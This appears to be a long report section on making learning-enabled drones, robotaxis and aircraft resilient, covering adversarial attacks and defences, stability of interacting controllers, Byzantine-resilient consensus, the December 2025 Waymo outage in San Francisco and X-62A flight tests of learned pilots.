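In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested emergency landings with this division of work in a simulated city. Ordinary software found flat surfaces, GPT-5 ranked them, and a conventional controller flew the drone to the highest-ranked one. GPT-5 then checked a close-up image before the drone descended. The drone landed safely in 15 of 20 trials. In the other five, it chose cluttered rooftops twice, chose a highway twice, and ran out of attempts once, partly because GPT-5 mistook pipes for birds.

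The second check was useful in a trial where GPT-5 chose a highway as the landing site. The highway looked empty at first, but a car was on it by the time the drone arrived, so GPT-5 cancelled the landing. It then kept choosing the same highway until a gap in the traffic let the drone land.

Slow responses are a serious limitation. GPT-5 took an average of 26 seconds to respond, and safe landings took an average of 2.2 rounds with two responses each, or nearly two minutes. If its position error grew by 0.1 metres a second, a drone without a trusted position would be off by more than 11 metres after that time. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded in under 4 seconds but chose unsafe places more often. Much stronger models have replaced both, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but a drone must still land before its position error grows too large.

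The experiment also assumed that the camera, laser scanner and motors were trustworthy, so it did not test whether the drone could find a new landing place while someone was deceiving it. A cautious design would keep a simple landing plan ready and let the language model improve on it only if time allows.

### Attacks on learned perception and policies

Attackers can also exploit a system's neural networks. A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can completely change a network's output. Consider a simple model that multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. If random noise moves every pixel up or down by 0.01, most of the changes cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.01. If an attacker chooses the direction for each pixel, all the changes add up, and the output moves by 1, a hundred times as much as with noise of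 the same size.

Bagchi and colleagues note in their 2019 vision paper that an attacker without access to a neural network can train a similar one, find images that fool it, and often fool the original with the same images. Attackers may also target the training data. SoS-VO's *Resilient Control of Cyber-Physical Systems with Distributed Learning* describes a project on systems that learn from crowd-sourced data, where an attacker could contribute false examples.

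The most common defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst inputs that a simulated attacker can find:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta,\, x + \delta)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\delta$ is the attacker's change and $\varepsilon$ is its maximum size. The defence often fails against attacks that the simulation left out. In ARMOR's tests, a policy trained in this way succeeded in 83% of missions against the kinds of attack it had trained on. When researchers trained it only on false satellite positions and then attacked the gyroscope, it never succeeded and crashed in 60% of missions. ARMOR itself succeeded in 60% of missions in the same test and never crashed, but its success rate fell to 50% when the attack also affected the accelerometer.

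A certified bound is stronger, because it covers every change up to a stated size, including ones nobody has thought of. In the pixel example, a change of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel can move the output by at most $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \varepsilon = 100\,\varepsilon$. A verifier can calculate a similar bound for a real network. Suppose it proves that an attack of the permitted size moves the camera's position estimate by at most 0.3 metres, and the estimate is normally within 0.3 metres of the truth. The total error is then at most 0.6 metres, and the toy drone stays within 2.6 metres of its line.

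Large networks are often too complicated for this, so engineers can use randomised smoothing instead. They add random noise to many copies of an input and take a majority vote of the network's answers. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved that if the winning answer has probability at least $p$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, no change smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the limit is 0.58, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. A sticker that turns 100 pixels from black to white makes a change of 10, which is far above the limit.

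Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose a related method to protect the language model in their upper layer. It divides a prompt's words into separate groups, has the model answer from each group, and takes the majority answer. Suppose seven of nine answers pick the same landing site. If each altered word affects only one group, an attacker who changes two words can change at most two answers, which still leaves a five-to-four majority for that site. The researchers have not tested the method, and a model may not give useful answers from a fraction of a prompt.

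### Control as a game

Adversarial training treats defence as a game in which one side minimises the damage and the other maximises it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also solves a game, but it assumes the controller knows the true state, and an attack on the sensors breaks that assumption.

If an attacker can observe a fixed defence, a randomised one may work better. Suppose a drone has two sensors and can check only one of them against a landmark each minute. An unchecked false reading moves the drone 10 metres off course if it comes from the first sensor and 5 metres if it comes from the second. If the drone always checks the first, the attacker falsifies the second and moves it 5 metres. If the drone chooses at random, checking the first sensor two-thirds of the time and the second otherwise, the average error is 3.3 metres whichever sensor the attacker falsifies.

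Solutions for realistic systems are much harder to find. Fawzi and colleagues describe earlier research on a game between a controller and someone jamming its signals. Those earlier researchers proved that an equilibrium exists, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, but only for systems with a single state variable.

### Stating a goal against an attacker

A resilience goal for gusts can include a probability, such as recovery from 99 gusts out of 100. That probability means little for a deliberate attack, because an attacker who finds the one case in 100 that prevents recovery can repeat it. Conformal prediction has the same problem, since an attacker can make the next flight differ from the calibration flights. A resilience goal for attacks should therefore cover every attack within stated limits.

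For the toy drone with three position sensors, the goal might be "In gusts of up to 1 metre a second, and with any one position sensor reporting any values for any length of time, the drone shall stay within 2.3 metres of its line." Using the median of the three readings meets this goal if the readings that haven't been falsified are within 0.3 metres of the true position. The goal limits how many sensors the attacker can falsify but not how large the false readings can be. A certified image classifier is instead guaranteed against an attacker who can change every pixel, but only slightly.

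No design can meet the same goal against every attacker. Bagchi and colleagues write in their vision paper that if an attacker has full knowledge of a system and its defences, and unlimited computing power, there is "no hope for resilience" beyond the learning model's fundamental limits. For the three-sensor drone, the attacker needs much less, because two sensors giving matching false readings are enough. To tolerate two false sensors, the drone would need five position sensors, set up so that no single transmitter could deceive more than two of them.

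## Do the guarantees hold when several adaptive systems interact?

In their 2019 vision paper, Bagchi and colleagues say that getting adaptive systems to work together when different organisations build them independently is a major challenge that remains "unaddressed". In their example, a phone app might adjust itself to stay responsive with good image quality while the operating system adjusts the phone to stay responsive and save energy, and each could undo the other's changes. Nobody is in charge of ranking the goals of two systems with different owners, as an engineer can for a single system.

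The vision paper suggests some way for the systems to negotiate and a common interface through which each would declare what it can change and which goals those changes affect. In their 2026 survey, Bagchi and colleagues add that the incentives of the systems' owners may only partly align, and that regulation and competition can prevent cooperation.

### Two stable loops that are unstable together

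Suppose an app should show video at 30 frames a second but is running at 24. The app can speed up by lowering the picture quality, and the operating system can speed it up by raising the processor's clock speed. Each has a controller that measures the frame rate once per step and corrects $c$ times the error. A controller acting alone multiplies the error by $1 - c$, so it converges for any $c$ between 0 and 2. When both act on the same measurement, their corrections add up:

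$$e_{t+1} = (1 - c_1 - c_2)\,e_t.$$

Both designers might try to remove the whole error in one step, using learned models that slightly underestimate the effect of each change, so that $c = 1.2$ for both. The table shows the frame rate.

| Step | One controller | Both controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 31.2 | 38.4 |
| 2 | 29.8 | 18.2 |
| 3 | 30.0 | 46.5 |

Testing either controller alone would not reveal the problem. Better models would not solve it, because with $c = 1$ for both controllers, the frame rate would swing between 24 and 36 forever. If $n$ identical controllers share a measurement, each must keep $c$ below $2/n$, so a designer has to know how many controllers share it.

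Conflicting targets cause a less visible failure. Suppose the app still targets 30 frames a second, the operating system targets 25 to save energy, and $c = 0.5$ for both. The frame rate settles at 27.5 after one step, which looks stable. But at every later step the app lowers the picture quality to gain 1.25 frames a second, and the operating system slows the processor enough to cancel the gain. The picture keeps getting worse, with no increase in frame rate, until the app or the operating system reaches the end of its range.

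### The small-gain condition

Engineers can rule out both failures by checking how strongly each part reacts to the other. A part's gain, $\gamma$, is the largest response it can eventually make when the other part's changes never exceed 1. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966, applies to two parts that are each stable alone. The loop that joins them is also stable if

$$\gamma_1\,\gamma_2 < 1.$$

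In words: a disturbance that travels all the way round the loop comes back smaller.

The two conflicting controllers fail this test. If the operating system takes away one frame a second, the app eventually adds exactly one back, and if the app adds one, the operating system eventually takes exactly one away, so both gains are 1. In the example with growing swings, each gain is 1.5 and the product is 2.25.

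One remedy is to make the operating system return halfway to its default clock speed at each step before it applies its correction. This reduces both its gain and the product to 0.5. The frame rate then settles at 30. The operating system has slowed the processor by the equivalent of 5 frames a second, and the app has compensated by lowering picture quality. A designer who chooses this remedy has in effect given priority to the app's speed target.

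The condition is conservative because it does not account for the direction and timing of each response. For example, two controllers with $c = 0.5$ and the same target would together remove the whole error in one step, but they fail the condition because their gains are both 1.

Gains can also show how damage to one machine endangers another. Suppose that, in a toy model, two drones carry a crate between them, and each metre that one strays pulls the other 0.4 metres in the same direction every second. A healthy drone's error can reach twice the size of a steady disturbance, so each gain is $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ and the product is 0.64. If wear halves the effectiveness of one drone's motors, its error can reach four times the disturbance, and its gain rises to 1.6. The product becomes 1.28, and the errors of both drones grow by about 4% a second, even though the worn drone would be stable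 if it flew alone.

### Contracts between parts

An assume-guarantee contract states what a part will do, provided its surroundings behave in a stated way. For each drone carrying the crate, the contract might be "I stay within 2 metres of my line, assuming that the other drone stays within 2 metres of its own and gusts move me by at most 0.2 metres a second." At the edge of the strip, the worst next position is

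$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 2 + 0.2 = 2.$$

The two guarantees can depend on each other without circularity because each drone's next position depends only on where both drones are now. If both start inside their strips, both are inside a second later, and the same argument covers every second after that.

Contracts suit systems with separate owners because each owner can check its own part without seeing inside the other. A company can retrain a learned controller as often as it likes, as long as the new version meets the contract. But when wear halves one drone's effectiveness, its worst next position becomes 2.5 metres. That drone can no longer meet its contract, so the healthy drone's guarantee no longer holds either.

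The difficulty is finding contracts that fit together. Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025), in *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, do this by treating each part's influence on its neighbours as a disturbance and calculating the largest one that each part can tolerate. For two parts, their procedure is:

1. Calculate the largest disturbance that part 1 can tolerate while meeting its requirement.
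2. Add a limit to part 2's requirement so that its influence on part 1 never exceeds that amount.
3. Calculate what part 2 can tolerate under its stricter requirement, and limit part 1 in the same way.
4. Repeat until neither requirement changes.

Suppose both drones start on their lines in still air and must stay within 1 metre of them for three seconds. Each can tolerate a pull of up to 0.57 metres a second. If the crate transmits 0.4 of each drone's error to the other, the pull is at most 0.4 metres a second, which both can tolerate, so the procedure stops at once. If it transmits 0.6, the pull could be too strong for the first drone unless the second stays within $0.57/0.6 = 0.95$ metres. Under that limit the second drone tolerates a pull of only 0.54 metres a second, so the first has to stay within 0.91 metres. The limits keep shrinking by about 5% each time, and the procedure never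 finishes.

Monir and colleagues prove that the contracts are correct provided the procedure stops. For two parts, they also prove that the contracts allow the largest disturbances possible when the limits are the same in every direction. With three or more parts, an engineer has to divide each part's tolerance among its neighbours, and the resulting contracts may be stricter than necessary.

Their main case study is a simulated direct-current power grid with two sources and three loads, one newly connected. Every unit's voltage had to be within 45 volts of the nominal 450 at the fifteenth time step. The procedure calculated that the new load could tolerate the least influence from its neighbours, 24.73 volts per step, while another load could tolerate 75.66. In simulations from four random starts, every voltage reached the permitted range in time.

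The four runs are only an illustration, and the grid's main requirement does not cover durability because it applies to a single time step. The method also checks parts whose behaviour is fixed, so a controller that continues to learn would need a new check after each update. Monir and colleagues leave the design of controllers that satisfy a given contract to future work.

### Agreeing when a member lies

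A contract does not protect a team if a member deliberately breaks it. Teams of drones often have to agree on a number, such as a cruising altitude or a meeting time, without a central coordinator. Usually, each drone repeatedly averages its own value with those its neighbours report. One hostile drone can defeat this method by always reporting the same false value, because the others gradually converge on it.

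LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a simple defence called W-MSR. The team chooses a number $F$, the most hostile members it intends to tolerate. In each round, every honest drone:

1. collects its neighbours' values and sorts them;
2. discards the $F$ highest values that are above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$;
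3. discards the $F$ lowest values that are below its own in the same way;
4. averages its own value with those that remain.

Suppose five drones can all communicate with one another and $F = 1$. Four honest drones propose altitudes of 50, 52, 54 and 56 metres, and a hostile one reports 500.

| Drone's own value | Values it discards | Values it averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 50, 52, 54, 56 | 53 |
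| 52 | 500, 50 | 52, 54, 56 | 54 |
| 54 | 500, 50 | 52, 54, 56 | 54 |
| 56 | 500, 50 | 52, 54, 56 | 54 |

Ordinary averaging would have sent all four to 142.4 metres. The drones using W-MSR never identify the hostile one, and three of them also discard an honest value. If the hostile drone reported 55 instead, the others might use that value, but they would still stay between 50 and 56. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that honest members' values never leave the range of the honest starting values, whatever the shape of the network.

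Reaching agreement does depend on the network. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight members in two groups of four, with each member linked to all the others in its own group and to exactly two in the other group. If one group starts at 50 metres, the other starts at 60, and $F = 2$, every member discards both values from the other group, so the groups never agree even though every member reports its true value.

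To state the condition, take any two non-overlapping groups $S_1$ and $S_2$. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the members of each that receive values from at least $F+1$ others outside their own group. With at most $F$ hostile members in the whole network, each sending the same value to all its neighbours, W-MSR always reaches agreement exactly when every such pair of groups satisfies

$$X_1 = S_1 \quad \text{or} \quad X_2 = S_2 \quad \text{or} \quad |X_1| + |X_2| \ge F+1.$$

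Enough members must receive more outside values than they discard, so that the hostile members cannot be the only link between two groups. LeBlanc and colleagues call such a network $(F+1, F+1)$-robust. If each honest member can instead have up to $F$ hostile neighbors, *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) explains that a stronger property, $(2F+1)$-robustness, is sufficient.

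Drones with weak radios may not have that many links. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to achieve the greatest possible robustness with the fewest links. *Dynamic Leader-Follower Consensus with Adversaries* (2025) relaxes the network requirements for a team following a leader by having members relay messages for one another. Where standard methods fail, the algorithm in *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) still guarantees agreement for some of the followers.

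Expelling suspected members can isolate honest ones. *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (2025) reports a simulation in which removing a hostile member cut two honest ones off from the rest. W-MSR also failed on that network, even without an attack, because the network had too few links. The team reached agreement once its members chose new neighbours and rebuilt the network.

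Filtering positions takes more care than filtering altitudes. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2025) points out that filtering each coordinate separately guarantees only that the result stays inside a box around the honest values. If three honest drones are at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), the box includes (9, 9), which is well outside the triangle they form and might be inside a building.

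### What learning adds to a team, and what it weakens

The proof by LeBlanc and colleagues holds for any weights in the average that add up to 1, provided none falls below a fixed positive minimum. A neural network could therefore learn to choose the weights, perhaps giving more weight to a drone with a better altimeter. In the example, the drone at 50 metres might give a weight of 0.7 to the value 56 and 0.1 to each of the others. It would then move to 54.8 metres, still inside the honest range.

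The guarantee no longer holds if the network also selects which values to discard, or produces the new altitude directly. An attacker could then look for reports that the network wrongly accepts. A designer can restore the safe range by running the fixed filter first and limiting the network to choosing weights, much as a safety filter limits a learned policy.

Learning can also undermine the assumption that at most $F$ members fail, because drones that run the same trained network share its flaws. Shared infrastructure has the same effect. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots learned from one another's successes and failures, and 22 of them had faults during the run. Compute and network faults affected 18 robots, while hardware faults such as bad joints and batteries affected six.

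### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, reported in a filing with the state's utilities regulator that it had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. The company had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

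The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car needed outside help to continue. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. A summary of a later hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops, not cars. The summary also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

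City agencies identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had records of at least four. SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

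### Did each car's caution protect the fleet?

Waiting for confirmation is sensible for a single car, but hundreds of cars doing so at once can overwhelm the remote workers they all depend on. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has per car, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every 100 minutes, and the workers can answer 10 requests a minute. The cars send 8 requests a minute, and none waits long. If an outage makes each car ask once every 50 minutes, the cars start sending 16 a minute. After 55 minutes, about 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes about 20 minutes to answer, even though the cars are as careful as before and the workers are just as fast.

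Stopped cars can also create more requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggests that the jam may be hard to clear if the company manages each car independently. If each stopped car causes half a further request on average, the total number of requests doubles. If it causes one or more, the total keeps growing, as in a feedback loop with a gain of 1 or above.

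A contract would have exposed the weak point. The remote workers might guarantee an answer within a minute, assuming at most 10 requests a minute. Each car might guarantee not to block a lane for longer than a minute, assuming it gets its answer in time. During a surge, the workers' assumption fails first, and then the cars' does. The cars therefore need a fallback that does not use the shared resource, such as pulling over without permission. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for such fallback states. A car stopped in front of an ambulance can endanger the patient inside, although designers of safety filters often treat a stopped vehicle as safe.

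Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights, and a way to mark a blacked-out area so that cars there send fewer requests. In the invented example, an alert after five minutes would come while fewer than 30 cars were waiting, and limiting each car to one request every 80 minutes would prevent a lasting backlog. Waymo also told the hearing that it had trained more hotline staff and begun to rank problems by urgency. The city wants further measures, including emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them.

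The alert and the map marking apply only to power cuts, but other events have since stopped many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymos, some of which ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, several Waymos caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

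Five days after that report, Waymo paused all service in the city before the next storms arrived. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November, with no end date. Pausing early keeps the cars from blocking emergency vehicles, but it also stops the rides that a resilience goal for a taxi fleet would normally require it to maintain.

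## How have these combinations performed on real machines?

The San Francisco outage was an unplanned test that exposed a weakness testing one car at a time would have missed. Planned tests are usually much smaller, so how much they can prove depends on their design.

### What a test has to include

A test of a resilience goal should include perturbations that the system did not meet in training. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that a model's accuracy on test data can give false confidence, because relying on it assumes that future data will resemble past data. They want engineers to measure how gracefully a learned component fails and how well it recovers from faults. For a drone, this means recording when each perturbation began, how far the drone strayed, when it returned and how long it then stayed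 on course.

The number of trials matters too. If a drone fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect record at 95% confidence.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
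| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To support the claim that a drone recovers from 99 gusts in 100, a crew needs to test it in about 300 gusts without a failure. If the drone fails once, the crew needs 473 trials.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose a crew tests 30 gusts a day for ten days, and a badly mounted sensor would spoil every trial on the day it came loose. The crew then has only ten independent trials for that fault, and even if it never appears, it could still occur on up to 26% of days.

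### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The best-known flight tests of learned controllers took place on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Its software can make it handle like other aircraft. In December 2022 the school and DARPA, the US military's research agency, first let machine-learning agents fly it. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues, though the flights differed in some ways from the simulations.

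The aircraft's main safeguard dates from the late 1990s, long before the agents, and monitors more than 200 limits, according to the trade publication The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. This is close to the Simplex architecture, with a person as the last part of the backup. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the publication that just after a trip the aircraft still seems to be getting into trouble, and then slowly improves. Because of the trips, the school could rate all these flights as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

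The agents' first campaign was part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch the agent off.

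TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024) adds that the agents broke none of the training rules, which set safety and ethical limits. An earlier agent had beaten a human pilot 5–0 in a simulator, but its developers had not yet trained it to follow those rules. The Washington Times (2024) reports that neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won the real dogfights.

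The team reprogrammed the agents almost daily, so the 21 flights shouldn't be read as repeated trials of one controller. The pilots never used the switch, which shows only that they saw no need to intervene. To judge how much an agent depends on its safeguard, an engineer would need to know how often the automatic trips disconnected it, because an agent that caused a trip on every flight could have the same perfect safety record as one that never caused any.

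In May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the X-62A while agents manoeuvred it against a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reports that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

### A barrier function on a fighter jet

A safety trip ends the experiment, which is a nuisance in testing and would be a serious problem on a mission. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler safeguard on the same aircraft. Their filter, Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state and finds the smallest safety margin along the way, $h_I$. It then mixes the pilot's command $k_d$ with the backup command $k_b$:

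$$k = (1-\lambda)\,k_d + \lambda\,k_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h_I)}.$$

If the margin is an altitude in feet and $\beta = 0.01$, the backup contributes 5% of the command at 300 feet, half at 69 feet and all of it at zero. Unlike the usual barrier-function filter, Guardrails does not solve an optimisation problem or calculate how $h_I$ changes with each state variable, which would be slow for an aircraft.

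The backup is a level turn through 180 degrees. At speed $V$ and bank angle $\phi$, its radius is

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g\,\tan\phi}.$$

An aircraft flying at 200 metres a second straight towards the edge of its permitted area needs about 2.4 kilometres to turn away at a 60-degree bank, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. Guardrails must therefore begin to act before the aircraft gets that close to the edge.

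Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on five flights in September 2024 with a human pilot who tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above the 22,700-foot ceiling and then dive below the 18,700-foot floor, but the aircraft stayed within both limits. Guardrails passed all 14 test points, including tests of acceleration and position limits. The researchers believe these were the first flights of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

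In flight, the aircraft briefly exceeded its 4 g acceleration limit by a fraction of a g, even though Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g. The proof relies on a model in which this cannot happen, because acceleration approaches the commanded value without overshooting. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind. Engineers could allow for the overshoot with a small margin, such as a commanded limit of 3.5 g, but they needed the flight to find out how large the overshoot was.

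The 14 passes involved different limits, so they do not give a failure rate for any one limit. They also tested the filter with a human pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* presents Guardrails as suitable for AI pilots too, but a learned agent may approach a limit in ways that a test pilot would not think of. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) paired a barrier-function filter with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation, using a detailed model of the X-62A heading towards another aircraft.

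### The latest flights

In April 2026, learned agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards other aircraft. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports 27 interceptions in eight flights. This is a good demonstration of learned control with a real sensor, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that a parallel programme put an outside developer's agent on the aircraft and tested stronger rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits their users set.

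The work has also spread beyond the X-62A. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a person supervising. The X-62A is receiving a new radar, more computing power and better data links. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reports that the Air Force has more than 30 proposals for experiments on the X-62A in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years, although the organisers had planned to choose only three. Pilots will remain on board for safety.

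These tests are strong evidence that a trusted safeguard can make it safe to experiment with a learned pilot, but much weaker evidence of resilience. They involved a human opponent, a stubborn test pilot and real sensor data, but the published accounts do not describe a jammed control surface or a false sensor reading. The safety trip also relies on a pilot to finish the recovery, so it could not work the same way on an uncrewed aircraft.

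### Recovering from damage nobody planned for

DARPA announced its Learning Introspective Control (LINC) programme in 2021 to help ground vehicles, ships, robots and drone swarms respond to events that their designers had not predicted. A damaged machine was meant to learn how its behaviour had changed, update its controller in real time and show its operator what it could still do.

The last part matters because many of these machines have human drivers. Suppose a tracked robot's left track delivers only half the commanded speed. If the driver commands 1 metre a second on both sides, the robot turns left in a tight circle. A controller that learns about the damage can double the left command so the robot drives straight. But if the motor accepts commands only up to 1.5 metres a second, the robot can drive straight at no more than 0.75 metres a second. A driver who does not know this may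 plan an escape that the robot is too slow to complete.

Lupu and colleagues at Caltech worked on this problem with support from LINC. *MAGIC-VFM* describes their controller for a tracked vehicle and a car-like robot. A large pretrained vision model converts pictures of the ground into features, and a second network uses these features to predict how strongly each command will move the vehicle. As in Neural-Fly, an adaptive law with a stability proof adjusts only the second network's last layer during operation.

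In outdoor tests on slopes, with slippage and weakened actuators, the controller followed commands more accurately than an adaptive controller that lacked visual information about the ground. These conditions are appropriate for testing resilience. But the researchers chose the faults, and tracking accuracy does not measure how often or how quickly a vehicle would recover from unplanned damage.

### Learned controllers against classical ones

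In 2020 it was reasonable to doubt that machine learning had added much to control. *What We've Learned to Control* (Recht, 2020) reviewed work on the linear quadratic regulator, a basic problem in which the controller of a linear system minimizes a combined penalty for deviation from a target and control effort. With enough data, the best approach is to estimate the system's dynamics and then treat the estimate as exact. Engineers had been doing this since the mid-1960s, so Recht concluded that the new theory had mainly confirmed their practice.

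The toy drone shows why the old practice works so well. Suppose the cost for each second is $x^2 + u^2$, the squared error plus the squared command. With healthy motors and no wind, the best policy is $u = -0.618\,x$. A designer who underestimates the motors' effectiveness by 10% would choose $u = -0.647\,x$, which raises the total cost by only 0.15%, so a more sophisticated learner could improve very little on this problem.

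Recht also compared two robots that catch a ball in a cup. One used deep reinforcement learning and two cameras, trained for three days on the robot itself, and caught the ball in a wastepaper basket. The other used model predictive control, one camera and simple physics, and caught the ball in a normal-sized toy cup. Recht could not see why anyone who had watched both would commit entirely to reinforcement learning.

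Since then, researchers have largely replaced long training on real robots with training in fast simulators. In 2022 Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes by simulating thousands of robots at once. In 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues reported that a learned drone controller had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Recht's comparison is therefore outdated as a judgment of reinforcement learning, although the result about the basic problem still holds.

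Kaufmann and colleagues' racing drone was faster than the human champions but less resilient in one respect. It had not been trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can often carry on after hitting a gate if the drone still works.

In 2023, Song and colleagues directly compared reinforcement learning with optimal control in drone racing, and reinforcement learning won. They attributed the advantage to what each method optimised. The optimal controller planned a path and then followed it, even when an unmodelled effect had made that path a poor choice. The learned policy optimised progress through the gates, so it could switch to a different path.

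*Leveling the Playing Field*, a 2025 comparison by Kunapuli and colleagues, found a smaller gap between learned and classical controllers on a quadrotor with a fixed arm whose tip had to follow a moving target. Earlier comparisons had often favoured the learned controller by giving it a better description of the task, more suitable tuning data or more information about the path ahead. With equal treatment, the classical controller had a smaller error once it had settled, which made it better for slow tasks, while the learned one responded better to rapid changes and so suited agile tasks.

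For a resilience goal, this suggests using the learned controller in the first seconds after a gust and the classical one to hold position afterwards. But Kunapuli and colleagues compared the controllers on tracking, and their rankings may not hold when a motor is broken.

The methods also need very different amounts of data. Schoellig and colleagues describe model-free reinforcement learning as "data hungry". By contrast, they tuned one setting of a conventional controller for a simulated cart and pole with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to choose the next value to test. It found a nearly optimal value after five 30-second trials. Tuning one setting is much easier than learning a whole policy, so an engineer who already has a good controller structure may need only two and a half minutes of data to adjust it.

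Learned policies need less computing time, and a network that imitates a predictive controller also takes the same time at every step. The robustness of learned policies is harder to judge. Engineers often train a policy on many randomly altered versions of a simulator, so that the real machine will resemble at least some of them. Schoellig and colleagues note that this usually reduces performance by an amount that is hard to predict.

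They call for benchmarks that measure data needs, prior knowledge, computing time, robustness, safety and generalisation as well as task performance. Benchmarks should also measure recovery. For example, one could cut a drone motor's thrust halfway through every run and measure how long the drone takes to return to its path. The score would include runs in which the drone never returns.

### How much evidence is there?

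Nobody seems to have counted how many control methods with guarantees have run on real hardware, but few appear to have. Schoellig and colleagues say that networks that imitate predictive controllers have rarely been used on hardware despite much theory, and they cite six examples. Barrier functions had a large literature long before Guardrails flew. A hardware demonstration may also leave out the guarantee, as in *Pixels to Proofs*, where the real robot arms ran without the tubes that the theorem requires.

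Published results are also often difficult to check. Schoellig and colleagues found released code for only 38 (20.9%) of 182 papers in the learning-based control sessions at the Conference on Decision and Control from 2016 to 2025. They looked for links in the abstracts and for GitHub projects that mention each paper, then checked the results by hand. They may have missed code on other sites, so the true share could be higher, but other researchers probably cannot rerun most of these methods without writing the code themselves.

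Data on failures are scarcer still. In their 2026 survey, Bagchi and colleagues expect this to continue because data from physical systems are expensive to collect and label. They suggest creating synthetic data and learning from near-failures. A delivery fleet might record 50 near misses for every collision, but these help only if they have the same causes as collisions. Engineers would learn little about a crash caused by a false position signal from 50 close passes in gusty wind.

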